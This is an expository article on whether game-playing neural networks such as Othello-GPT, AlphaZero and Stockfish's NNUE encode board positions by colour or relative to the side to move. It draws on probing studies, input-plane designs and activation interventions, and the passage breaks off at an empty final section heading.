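# Mine and theirs or black and white: how networks trained on two-player games encode the board

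## Two ways to label a board, and how to look for them in a network

A neural network that plays a two-player board game, or predicts the moves in one, needs some record of which pieces are where, and it can label them in two ways. An *absolute code* labels each square black, white or empty. A *relative code* labels each square mine, theirs or empty from the point of view of the *side to move*, the player whose turn it is. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one code into the other. The difference matters more inside a network, because an untouched piece's relative label changes every time the turn passes.

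Engines in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, shogi and Go, receive positions already written in the relative code. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It received no board, so it must have learned any code it has. Li and colleagues searched its activations for black and white discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, searched the same network for mine and theirs, and found a much simpler encoding. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls the relative code "egocentric". *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls it "side-specific", but uses the absolute code for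 its own chess probes.

### One position in both codes

Othello players take turns placing discs, each black on one side and white on the other, on an eight-by-eight board. Under the United States Othello Association's *Tournament Rules*, the new disc must bracket an unbroken line of opposing discs, in any direction, between itself and another disc of its own colour. The player then flips every bracketed disc. A player must make such a move if one is available and otherwise forfeits the turn.

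The game starts with White on d4 and e5 and Black on d5 and e4. In the sample game in the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black opens on c4, which brackets the white disc on d4 and turns it black. White replies on c3, which brackets d4 again, this time along the diagonal from c3 to e5, and turns it back. Here are the occupied squares just before and just after White's reply:

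| Square | Colour before | Relative label before (White to move) | Colour after | Relative label after (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c3 | empty | empty | white | theirs |
| c4 | black | theirs | black | mine |
| d4 | black | theirs | white | theirs |
| d5 | black | theirs | black | mine |
| e4 | black | theirs | black | mine |
| e5 | white | mine | white | theirs |

In the absolute code, White's move changes the labels of two squares: c3, where the new disc is placed, and d4, where a disc is flipped. In the relative code, every disc already on the board switches between "mine" and "theirs" except the one on d4. That disc keeps its label because the changes in its colour and in the side to move cancel out.

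Black moves first, so while the players alternate, the *parity* of the move count (whether it is odd or even) gives the side to move. If White cannot move and forfeits a turn, Black plays twice in a row, and from then on the parity of the discs placed gives the wrong player. Nanda and colleagues assign the labels mine and yours by odd and even timesteps, which matches the relative code only if nobody has passed or the record includes each pass. The models in *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers that learn one Othello-like game or a mixture, have a "skip" symbol in their vocabulary. If a record marks each pass with this symbol, parity still gives the side to move. Published descriptions of Othello-GPT differ on whether it has such a symbol. Li and colleagues count 60 symbols, one for each playable square, while Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*,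 a blog post that preceded the paper with Lee and Wattenberg, counts a 61st for passing.

In Go, the players place black and white stones on the points of a grid, and a stone stays where it is until the opponent captures it. Stones have no front or back, so if you swap all the colours and the player to move, the same placements remain available. Othello has the same symmetry. Chess does not quite have it, because White's pawns advance up the board and Black's advance down it. Swapping the colours in a chess position therefore creates a different problem unless you also turn the board round. Under FIDE's *Annex 82 Draft Laws of Chess*, White starts and the players then alternate. Chess has no passing, so the parity of the turn count always identifies the side to move.

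Relabelling the pieces and turning the board are separate steps. Relabelling changes black and white to mine and theirs and leaves each piece on its square, while changing the *board orientation* renumbers the squares. A chess programmer who wants the side to move always to play up the board has to do both when Black is to move. The programmer can turn the board either by mirroring it top to bottom, which moves Black's king from e8 to e1, or by rotating it 180 degrees, which moves the king from e8 to d1.

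The two steps are easy to confuse in Othello because they have the same effect on the starting position. Mirroring the four central discs left to right puts each one where a disc of the other colour stood. Li and colleagues list Black's opening moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4, whereas the World Othello Federation lists c4, d3, e6 and f5. The four discs alone don't show whether Li and colleagues' board is a mirror image of the Federation's or the same board with the colours exchanged. The two can be told apart after Black's first move, when a mirrored board has four black discs and one white, while a board with its colours exchanged has four white and one black.

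### Reading a label out of a network

A *board-input network*, such as AlphaZero's, receives the current position. A *move-sequence transformer*, such as Othello-GPT, receives only the list of moves so far and is trained to predict the next one. Each playable square is one token, or unit of Othello-GPT's vocabulary, so A4 is token 4 and H6 is token 58. The token does not indicate which player moved there or which discs the move flipped, and Li and colleagues gave the network no information about which squares are neighbours. The version that most later work examines was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network has to compute any information about colour or ownership from the order of the moves.

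A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the *residual stream*, which is 512 numbers long in Othello-GPT. The vector starts as a learned code for the token. In each of the eight layers, attention heads add information from the current and earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network adds the result of a computation on the token's own vector. A researcher can copy the vector after any layer and try to read the board from it.

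Researchers usually look for these labels with a *probe*, a classifier trained to predict labels they supply from the network's activations, while the network itself stays frozen. A *linear probe* for one square computes softmax(W·x), where x is the residual stream and the matrix W holds 512 weights for each of the three possible labels. Multiplying W by x gives three scores, which softmax turns into probabilities. Each label's weights form a direction in the space of activations, and its score measures how far x points along that direction. For this reason, *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes the linear probe as a supervised way of finding directions for chosen classes. A *nonlinear probe* adds a hidden layer and computes softmax(W₁·ReLU(W₂·x)), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. It can therefore respond to combinations of features, while a linear probe can only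 add their separate contributions.

That extra power is also a drawback. Nanda points out that a strong enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and work out the board by itself, so its accuracy would be weak evidence about the network. Li and colleagues guard against this by fitting the same probes to a copy of the network with random weights. Parts of the board are also easy to predict. Li and colleagues note that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the move list, because a square that has received a disc never becomes empty again. A probe that always answers "empty" is right about half the time.

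*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes a measure that addresses this worry. The *floor* is the score that a declared simple part of the input allows, and the *ceiling* is the best score that the whole input allows. The paper recommends reporting (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor). In Garg's test on transformers that pool the results of simulated studies, the raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of the available range that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The raw score therefore fell because there was less to recover, not because the representation had got worse. A three-way board score calls for the same caution, since it averages the easy question of whether a disc is there with the hard one of whose it is.

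### Colour as a product

The hard question has a simple algebraic form. Take an occupied square and write each fact about it as +1 or −1. Let c be the colour of the disc (+1 for black), p the side to move (+1 for Black) and r the ownership (+1 for mine). Then

c = r × p.

My disc is black if I am Black, and their disc is black if I am White. Suppose now that a network stores r and p, each along its own direction, and that a researcher fits a probe for c. There are four cases:

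| r | p | c = r × p | ReLU(r + p) | ReLU(−r − p) | Sum of the last two, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

A linear rule computes a score s = a·r + b·p + d and outputs "black" when s is positive. Getting both black cases right requires a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0, which add up to d > 0. Getting both white cases right requires a − b + d < 0 and −a + b + d < 0, which add up to d < 0. Since d can't be both positive and negative, every linear rule gets at least one case wrong. The rule r + p − 1 > 0 outputs "black" only in the first row, so it gets every case right except the last.

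A fitted linear probe does not get even three of the four cases right. Training minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−c·s)), averaged over the examples. If the four cases are equally common, the four values of c·s add up to zero whatever the weights are. The loss is a convex function of c·s, so its average cannot be lower than its value at zero, which is log 2. Training reaches that minimum by setting every weight to zero, which makes the probe give each label a probability of one half every time. Getting three cases right would raise the loss on the fourth by more than it lowered the loss on the others.

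Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem, as the last column of the table shows. So if a network stores ownership and side to move linearly, a linear probe for colour will fail and a nonlinear one will succeed. A researcher who probes only for colour may then conclude that the network encodes the board nonlinearly. Nanda conjectured that this had happened with Othello-GPT, and that the nonlinear probe had combined "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" with an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. This holds exactly when the disc is black.

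Real games are not perfectly balanced, so a linear colour probe will usually score somewhat better than a coin toss on the occupied squares. A player who has just moved has gained at least two discs, the new one and a flipped one, and the opponent has lost at least one. In the example, after Black's opening move, four of the five discs are theirs from White's point of view. A probe that can read p can use this by guessing the colour of whoever moved last. One baseline in the paper by Nanda and colleagues picks the most likely colour for each square at each timestep, which measures how accurate guesses based on such regularities can be without a network.

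Ownership can also be computed from colour and side to move, since r = c × p. A network that stored colour and side to move would give a good linear probe for colour and a poor one for ownership. Separating the two hypotheses therefore requires comparing probes for both sets of labels on the same activations. Even then, a good linear score for ownership does not rule out colour, because a network could store both.

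### When only one side is to move

The comparison needs positions from both players' turns. If Black is to move in every position, p is always +1 and c = r, so the two sets of labels are identical. If White is always to move, c = −r, so both sets divide the discs into the same two groups, with the names swapped. A probe fitted only to one player's turns can therefore be perfectly accurate and still give no evidence about which code the network uses.

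This happens easily with chess because the standard text format for a game, as in "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", puts a period after each move number, just before White moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) follows earlier chess work in reading the network at each period, and it labels the pieces "mine" and "yours". At those points "mine" always means White. The scores may be sound, but relabelling every piece by colour would not change them.

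The remedy is to fit the probe on one player's turns and test it on the other's. A direction that represents colour should still give correct answers, while one that represents ownership should give reversed answers. Nanda fitted separate colour probes to Othello-GPT on positions with Black to move and positions with White to move, and found that their directions were nearly opposite. Pooling the two sets of positions under colour labels makes these directions largely cancel, as in the algebra of the four cases.

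### Changing a label and watching the moves

Even a well-chosen probe shows only a correlation. The network might encode the label without using it to choose the next move. To test this, researchers use an *intervention*. They change the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, let the network finish its computation, and check whether its predicted moves fit that board.

In the earlier Othello position, after Black opens on c4, White can play c3, c5 or e3. Suppose a researcher alters the activations so that the disc on d4 reads as white. If the network uses that label, it should stop predicting c3, which no longer brackets any discs, and start predicting b4, d6 and f4 alongside c5 and e3. No legal game reaches the altered position, because Black's first move always leaves a single white disc, so this is a harder test. Li and colleagues include a set of such unreachable positions.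 They score each case by taking the network's N most likely moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counting the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. For comparison, they also score the unaltered network's predictions against the altered board.

They alter the activations by gradient descent, changing x in small steps that each make the nonlinear probe more confident of the desired board. They repeat this at every layer from a chosen one to the last, because if they changed only one layer, later layers could still use information from before the edit. Nanda was wary of this method because it is powerful enough that it can push activations far from anything the network normally produces. With a linear probe, the edit can be much simpler. Nanda took the component of x along the mine-minus-theirs direction for a square and reversed its sign. Nanda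 and colleagues add a multiple of the probe's direction for mine, theirs or empty, x′ = x + α·v, where v is the direction and α sets the strength.

This kind of edit can also distinguish the two codes. A direction for "black" should make the network treat d4 as black on every turn, while a direction for "mine" should make it treat d4 as the color of whichever player is to move.

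## Engines whose input is turned to the player to move

Designers of game programs had to choose a point of view long before neural networks played well. Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* showed that a program could learn in eight or ten hours to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. The programmer supplied the rules, a sense of direction and a list of parameters that might matter, and the program had to find each parameter's sign and weight. The sign depends on which player's side the position is judged from, since an extra piece is good for one player and bad for the other.

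Stockfish 8, a leading chess engine of 2016, evaluates a position with a hand-written function, v = φ(s)·w, which multiplies a list of features φ(s) by tuned weights w and adds up the results. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) explain in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that many of these features have a White version, a Black version and a total, which is White's score minus Black's. These versions use an absolute code, based on White and Black rather than on the player to move, so swapping the colours changes the sign of the total.

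Neural networks for Go take the board as input point by point, and their designers tended to encode it from the perspective of the player to move. Even before AlphaGo Zero, at least one network that predicted Go moves received separate inputs for "our" and "opponent" liberties (the empty points next to a group of stones).

### AlphaGo Zero: own stones, opponent's stones and komi

AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go in 2017 and preceded AlphaZero, receives the board as a stack of 17 *planes*. Each plane is a 19-by-19 grid with one number for every point. The stack has this order:

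s = [Xₜ, Yₜ, Xₜ₋₁, Yₜ₋₁, …, Xₜ₋₇, Yₜ₋₇, C]

Xₜ has a 1 wherever the player to move has a stone and a 0 everywhere else. Yₜ does the same for the opponent's stones. The next seven pairs describe the seven previous positions, and C is a plane filled with a single number for the colour to play. DeepMind (2017) announced that the program uses only "the black and white stones" as its input. That is a fair account of the information, but the planes separate the stones of the player to move from the opponent's, so no plane is reserved for black stones.

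The earlier positions use the same labels as the present one, so Xₜ₋₁ holds the stones that the player now to move had one turn ago, not those of whoever was to move then. When the turn passes, the program therefore swaps the X and Y planes throughout the history, and the network doesn't have to relabel the stones.

In Go, the stones of the current position are not enough. Go forbids certain repetitions, so the legal moves depend on earlier positions, which the history planes help to show. The colour plane, C, is needed because of *komi*, the points that White receives as compensation for moving second. Suppose a game ends with the player to move controlling 184 points and the opponent 177, and komi is 7.5. If the player to move is White, White wins by 14.5 points. If it is Black, Black loses by half a point. The stone planes can be the same in both cases, so without C the network could not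 tell a win from a loss.

The colour plane thus serves to encode komi. Leela Zero, an open-source program built on the AlphaGo Zero design, has two such planes, one for a mover who receives komi and one for a mover who gives it. Users can set them to fractional values, which makes some sense for komi but not for colour. KataGo, a later open-source Go program, also has planes for the mover's and opponent's stones, along with hand-designed features such as liberties. It receives komi as a number from the mover's perspective, so it can play with different komi without changing the input format.

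### AlphaZero: fourteen planes per chess position and seven more

AlphaZero took over this design for chess and shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, call the current player P1 and the opponent P2, and they list these planes for chess:

| Content | Planes | Repeated for each position in the history |
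|---|---|---|
| P1's pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and king | 6 | yes |
| P2's pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and king | 6 | yes |
| How often the position has occurred | 2 | yes |
| Colour to play | 1 | no |
| Total number of moves | 1 | no |
| P1's castling rights, kingside and queenside | 2 | no |
| P2's castling rights, kingside and queenside | 2 | no |
| Moves without progress, for the 50-move draw | 1 | no |

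The first three rows make 14 planes per position, and the others add 7. A history of h positions therefore takes 14h + 7 planes, which is 21 for one position and 119 for the eight that AlphaZero normally receives. The shogi input has 362, partly because a captured piece changes sides and can return to the board, so there are also planes for the prisoners each player holds, again labelled P1 and P2.

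McGrath and colleagues write that a single position already captures the full state and that the history improves performance only marginally. However, the 21 planes omit one small part of the state, because they don't record whether the opponent has just advanced a pawn two squares. Chess allows an *en passant* capture only directly after such an advance, which a longer history would show the network.

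Board orientation hardly matters in Go because the rules stay the same when you rotate or reflect the board. AlphaGo Zero's training used all eight versions of every position. Chess lacks this symmetry, so AlphaZero's input code turns the board as well as relabelling the pieces. Silver and colleagues say only that it orients the board to the current player. McGrath and colleagues specify that when Black is to move, the code flips the board horizontally and vertically, which is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees.

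When the input is turned to the player to move, the move output must be turned too. AlphaZero's move output has 4,672 numbers, arranged in 73 planes of 8 by 8. The square gives the location of the piece to pick up, and the plane gives the way to move it. Of the planes, 56 cover the distances and directions of a queen, 8 cover knight moves and 9 cover promotions to a knight, bishop or rook. Silver and colleagues describe pawns as promoting from the seventh rank, without distinguishing White from Black. This fits only if Black's moves are also written on a turned board. Black's advance from e7 to e5 is then written as d2 to d4, and the program must translate it back before playing it.

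### One chess position with the colours reversed

A small position shows what the two ways of turning the board do. White, to move, has a king on e1, a rook on h1 and a pawn on e4, and may still castle kingside. Black has a king on e8 and a pawn on d5. Now reverse the colours and reflect the ranks. Black, to move, has a king on e8, a rook on h8 and a pawn on e5, with the right to castle kingside, while White has a king on e1 and a pawn on d4. The two players to move face exactly the same problem. These are the planes with something on them, for the original and for the reversed position under either convention:

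| Plane | White to move | Black to move, mirrored top to bottom | Black to move, rotated 180 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| My king | e1 | e1 | d1 |
| My rook | h1 | h1 | a1 |
| My pawn | e4 | e4 | d4 |
| Their king | e8 | e8 | d8 |
| Their pawn | d5 | d5 | e5 |
| My kingside castling right | yes | yes | yes |
| Colour to play | White | Black | Black |

If both positions have the same history of repetitions and quiet moves, the colour plane still differs after mirroring. The move-count plane also differs if it counts every move by either player, because White always moves after an even number of moves and Black after an odd number. The other planes are the same.

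Rotation also leaves five piece planes different. White castles kingside by moving the king from e1 to g1, but on the rotated board Black's king goes from d1 to b1, so the network has to learn both left-right versions of the same manoeuvre. The same is true of openings and every other pattern that depends on where the king and queen start. Leela Chess Zero, the open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, mirrors the board top to bottom in its standard input, so the mover's king always starts on e1. Both engines use the relative code, but only Leela's orientation makes the colour-reversed position look the same.

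The mirrored columns also show that chess networks do not need the colour plane as Go networks do. Chess has no komi, and once the board shows the position from the mover's side, no rule depends on whether the mover is White or Black. The plane is redundant even on a rotated board, because castling is the only rule that distinguishes left from right, and whenever castling is possible the mover's colour can be read from the king's square, which is e1 for White and d1 for Black.

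### A value that belongs to the mover

AlphaZero's network has a second output, v, which estimates the result of the game on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. Training reduces the squared error (z − v)², where z is the actual result. With a relative input, z has to be the result for the side to move. If White wins a game, every position in it with White to move gets the target +1 and every position with Black to move gets −1.

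To see why, suppose instead that the target were always White's result. The position above with White to move might then have a target of +1, and its colour-reversed twin, an equally good position for Black, a target of −1. On a mirrored board without a colour plane, the two inputs are identical. The guess that minimises the average squared error for these two targets is 0, so the network would learn to score a winning position as even. With a colour plane it could get both right, but it would have to learn to flip the sign of its output whenever that plane changed. Scoring the game from the mover's side removes the problem, since both inputs now have the target +1.

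The search has to keep track of which player each value is for. Suppose White considers a move, and the network gives the resulting position, with Black to move, a value of −0.6. That is bad for Black, so the search credits White's move with +0.6. A second simulation goes one move further, to a position where White is to move again, and the network gives it +0.3, which counts as −0.3 for Black's reply and +0.3 for White's original move. AlphaZero averages the values below each move, so after these two simulations White's move has a value of +0.45. In general, a value v found d moves after the position where a player is choosing counts as (−1)ᵈ·v for that player.

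A program that scored every position from White's side would need two rules for choosing a move, taking the highest score for White and the lowest for Black, but it would not need the sign changes. Both methods select the same moves, because the lowest of a set of numbers is minus the highest of their negatives. Scoring from the side of the player to move lets the program use one procedure for both players.

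The formula with (−1)ᵈ assumes that the player to move changes at every step. AlphaZero's Go output has 19 × 19 + 1 = 362 moves, and the extra one is a pass. A pass therefore counts as a step, and the assumption holds in Go. An Othello engine that skipped a forfeited turn without counting it as a step would get the sign wrong from then on.

### Keeping both points of view

Relabelling every piece on every turn adds almost no computation in a large network, which has to process the whole board anyway, but it would add a lot in Stockfish's current design. Since 2020 Stockfish has evaluated positions with NNUE, a small network built to examine millions of positions per second on an ordinary processor. Its first layer adds up one column of weights for each piece on the board. An ordinary move changes only two or three terms in that sum, so the program subtracts the old terms and adds the new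 ones instead of starting again. With a single relative code, all the labels would change with the turn and the program would have to rebuild the sum.

Stockfish avoids relabelling the pieces every turn by keeping two sums, each a list of numbers computed with the same weights. In the first, a, White's pieces are labelled "mine". In the second, b, Black's pieces are labelled "mine" and the board is turned to Black's side. The rest of the network computes g(a, b) if White is to move and g(b, a) if Black is. When the turn passes, the program swaps the order of the two lists and leaves the labels unchanged. The evaluation is still relative to the player to move, because the later layers always receive that player's view first.

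### What the choice is worth in playing strength

Silver and colleagues state that they could have used other representations and that training "worked robustly for many reasonable choices". They give no figures for other inputs, but they do report results for one other output format. A network that output a flat list of moves instead of planes did almost as well in chess and shogi but trained slightly more slowly.

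In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023) measured how much changing the input affects playing strength. They started from a 39-plane version of the AlphaZero input, with P1 and P2 pieces and a plane for en passant captures. They removed the colour plane and the move count and added 15 planes, including a mask of all the mover's pieces, a mask of all the opponent's, the difference in material, the pieces giving check and a chequerboard pattern. The new 52-plane input gained 96.7 ± 30.4 Elo points, which means an expected score of about 64% against an otherwise equal opponent.

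They dropped the colour plane because it can tilt the evaluation towards White whatever the position. White tends to score better. In the chess match against Stockfish that Silver and colleagues report, AlphaZero won 25 of its 50 games with White and drew the others, while with Black it won 3 and drew 47. A network given the colour may learn "White usually does better" as a shortcut, although the position already reflects the benefit of the first move.

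The loss figures partly fit this worry. Across three training runs of each version, the average error of the value output fell from 0.4448 to 0.4371, a difference far larger than the spread between runs. The accuracy of the predicted moves barely changed, from 58.63% to 58.67%. But Czech and colleagues made all their changes at once, so the material planes could explain the better value estimate just as well. They also used a method called *integrated gradients* to calculate how much each input contributes to the value output, and found that the colour plane had little influence in the original version. Removing this plane is therefore unlikely to have produced most of the gain.

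Both inputs in this comparison are relative, so the 96.7 points do not measure what the engine would lose with fixed planes for white and black pieces. One could measure that by training the same network on the same games with three different inputs: fixed colours plus a plane for the turn, relabelled pieces on an unturned board, and relabelled pieces on a turned board. Matches between the three networks would then separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the orientation. The training games could come from a collection like the one Czech and colleagues used, which has more than a million games between strong human players.

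### What probes find in AlphaZero

AlphaZero trained without human games, and McGrath and colleagues investigated whether its network still computes what human players talk about. They define a *concept* as any function of the network's input that returns a number, for example one that returns 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation and programmed 116 more, such as forks, pins and passed pawns.

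McGrath and colleagues fitted a linear probe for each concept at each layer and at many stages of training. Each of the network's 20 layers produces 16,384 activations, 256 for every square of the board. A probe with so many inputs could easily fit chance patterns in the data, so the fitting procedure penalises the size of the weights and sets most of them to zero. For continuous concepts, they typically fitted the probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. For these concepts they report r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the mean. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw input and to random targets.

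The probes for Stockfish 8's total score reached an r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards. Many concepts, including some that require looking a move ahead, became easier to read at around 32,000 steps. The probe for whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if the turn passed to them improved all the way through the network.

These concepts, like the input, are defined from the perspective of the player to move. The tables of custom concepts list versions for "mine", "opponent" and the difference between them, with none tied to White or Black. For the Stockfish concepts, McGrath and colleagues explain that they replaced White and Black with mine and opponent because AlphaZero represents positions from the playing side's view. However, their main text still describes the total as White's score minus Black's.

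This detail affects what the probes could find. If t is a score from the mover's side, and p is +1 when White is to move and −1 when Black is, then the score from White's side is p × t, the same kind of product as the colour of an Othello disc. If a layer stored t and p separately, and the two players' positions were otherwise alike, a linear probe for p × t would have an r² close to zero. An r² above 0.75 is therefore consistent with the tables' account that the targets were relabelled. It doesn't prove that account, because the network receives p in its colour plane and could in principle compute p × t itself.

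A second experiment depends on the point of view even more directly. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's own value output from the material on the board, with

v ≈ tanh(w·d + b),

where d lists the mover's surplus of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens over the opponent's. After 128,000 training steps the fitted weights came close to the conventional values of the pieces. One weight per piece type is enough here because v and d both belong to the mover. Had they used White's surplus and kept v as it was, the two players' turns would have cancelled out over a balanced set of positions.

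Two other methods analyzed the activations without choosing concepts first. One broke each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns. Some of these patterns mark the squares that the mover's pieces can reach diagonally, others mark the opponent's diagonal moves, and one pattern in the third layer counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. The other method used 1.4 million positions to measure which pieces in the input correlate with a single activation. One unit aligned with e4 responds to a pair of opposing central pawns in all twenty layers.

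So the distinction between mine and theirs runs through the whole network, from the first layer to the last. But it was already in the input. A probe for whose piece stands on a square needs no network at all, because it can copy the answer from the P1 and P2 planes. The architecture also makes it easy to keep. After the first layer, each layer computes

zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + g(zˡ⁻¹)),

so whatever the previous layer held passes straight on unless the learned part g removes it. A relative label at layer 20 may be one that the programmers wrote at layer 0 and that training never had a reason to erase.

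Training does seem to have given the network a more compact representation of the difference in material between the players. McGrath and colleagues found that a probe could read either player's material at every layer, including the input, before any training. The difference between the two became predictable only after training, and more so in deeper layers. Computing it from the input takes a weighted sum over 640 entries (five piece types for each of two players on 64 squares), which is too many for a probe limited to a few weights. The network therefore learned to compare the pieces of the player to move with the opponent's, but it did so from inputs and results that were already given in those terms.

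The same experiments would be more informative on a network whose input had fixed colour planes and a separate plane for the turn. If linear probes on its middle layers recovered ownership well and colour poorly, the network itself would have converted colour into ownership. The opposite test is possible with AlphaZero. Its input gives ownership and the colour to play, so it could work out which pieces are black and which are white if that helped. Probes for White's and Black's pieces, fitted on both players' turns, would show whether it does.

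## How relabelling the discs changed the reading of Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues built Othello-GPT to study whether language models that predict the next word well have memorised a long list of surface regularities or compute something about the process that produced the text. It is hard to tell which with ordinary text, because nobody can write down the process behind it. In Othello, the process is a board and a short set of rules, so a researcher can work out the board position after any list of moves and then look for it inside the network.

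### The first result: colours in a nonlinear code

They trained two networks of the same design. One learned from the 20 million random games, which they call the synthetic data. The other learned from championship games, whose players were trying to win. They collected 140,526 of these from two websites and used about 112,000 for training.

Li and colleagues gave neither network the rules, so they first checked whether the networks had learned to make legal moves. On games held back from training, the synthetic network's most likely move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network without any game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

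They then fitted probes for black, white and empty after each of the eight layers. These are the lowest error rates that each kind of probe reached at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The 1.7% error rate came after the seventh layer, where a nonlinear probe on the random network got 26.2% of the squares wrong. The probe's hidden layer therefore contributed very little by itself. A random network also preserves some information about the moves, so a probe that worked out the board from the moves on its own should have done well there too. Linear probes were only about six percentage points more accurate on the trained network than on the random one.

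The edits by gradient descent gave stronger evidence. Li and colleagues got the best results by editing every layer from the fourth onwards. On 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, the edited network made 0.12 errors per board, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On 1,000 boards that legal play cannot reach, it made 0.06 errors, against 2.59.

These errors come in pairs. The score counts only as many of the network's moves as there are legal moves, so each illegal move it counts takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.12 therefore means the network made a mistake on at most 6 boards in 100.

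The same edits can show which squares a prediction depends on. A square supports the predicted move if changing its label lowers the move's probability. In the synthetic network, the important squares were almost exactly the ones that make the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as you would expect from games in which people chose their moves strategically.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. They also concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way", which surprised some researchers. Every part of a transformer reads the residual stream through a matrix, so a feature stored along a direction is easy for the network to use and for a researcher to trace. Nanda expected networks to store features this way and writes that a truly nonlinear code would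 have contradicted many of his beliefs about how they work. He reports that, before his result, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was doing a computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the paper with Li, thought the code really was nonlinear.

### Neurons that fired on alternate moves

Nanda found the answer by looking at individual neurons, the units of the small feed-forward networks in each layer. Some were active only on odd moves in one game and only on even moves in another. On odd moves, one neuron seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2, and on even moves to the same squares with the colours swapped.

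The neuron responds to two opposite patterns when the discs are described by colour, but to only one when they are described by ownership, with their disc on D1 and my disc on E2. This pattern is useful for predicting moves because, if the next square on the diagonal beyond D1 is empty, the player to move can place a disc there and bracket the one on D1.

Nanda tested the idea across the whole board by fitting separate colour probes for Black's turns and White's turns. He describes the two probes' directions as "nearly negations of each other". He used four million games and left out the first and last five moves, where the activations were unusual.

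Nanda also tried the Black-to-move probe on White's turns. With its answers swapped, it worked fairly well, though less well in the corners, as expected if the network encodes discs relative to the player to move. This was a quick comparison on one layer and 100 test games, and Nanda says it would have been cleaner to train a single probe on all moves, with the labels swapped for one player.

### One probe for both players' turns

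Nanda and colleagues did exactly that, again on the synthetic network. They fitted a single linear probe per layer on positions from both players' turns, counting Black's discs as mine at odd timesteps and White's discs as mine at even ones. A probe that had learned to recognise black discs would therefore have been wrong on half of the turns. They tested the probes on 1,000 new games and published these accuracies, in per cent, where x⁰ to x⁷ stand for successive points in the residual stream:

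| Point | Colour, linear probe | Colour, nonlinear probe | Ownership, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰ | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| x¹ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| x² | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| x³ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| x⁴ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| x⁵ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| x⁶ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| x⁷ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

A linear probe for disc colour reaches only about 75% accuracy, while a linear probe for ownership reaches 99.6%. The ownership result shows that the network linearly encodes whether a disc is "mine" or "theirs". The colour result is also needed to identify how the network represents the board, because it shows that the network does not also linearly encode whether a disc is black or white.

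The first row gives scores for x⁰, which Nanda and colleagues define as the start of the residual stream, before any attention head has added information about earlier moves. At that point the vector can hold only the latest move and its place in the game. A guess based on the timestep alone is right for 61.8% of squares, and the two colour probes do hardly better. An ownership probe could not reach 90.9% there. The ownership scores probably start after the first layer, so their column should move down by one row. The software library that Nanda and colleagues used counts layers from zero, which may explain the misalignment.

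With the columns lined up again, the nonlinear colour probe follows the linear ownership probe closely but is always slightly behind. It scores 88.6% against 90.9% after the first layer, 96.3% against 97.2% after the third, and 98.7% against 99.4% after the sixth. Nanda had guessed that the nonlinear probe finds a disc's colour by combining its owner with the side to move. If so, its accuracy should rise with the ownership probe's and not exceed it, which matches the scores. Nobody examined how a nonlinear probe works internally to confirm this.

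The published table also reports accuracies of 34% to 37% for linear probes on a random network. That is close to random guessing among three labels, and a probe that always answered "empty" would do better. Li and colleagues got about 73% from a linear probe on a random network. The low accuracies may therefore come from an error in the baseline rather than from the network's weights, so the 73% figure is the better one to compare with.

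The other problem is passing, since an unrecorded pass reverses the labels from then on. Garg, who tested the released network, reports that its input does not mark passes. The network still chose a legal move in 98.67% of positions after a pass, compared with 99.94% of all positions, so it usually keeps track of whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues found that their probe became less accurate towards the end of the game but were unsure why. Passes are most common near the end, so reversed labels could explain part of the drop.

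### What a score of 75% means

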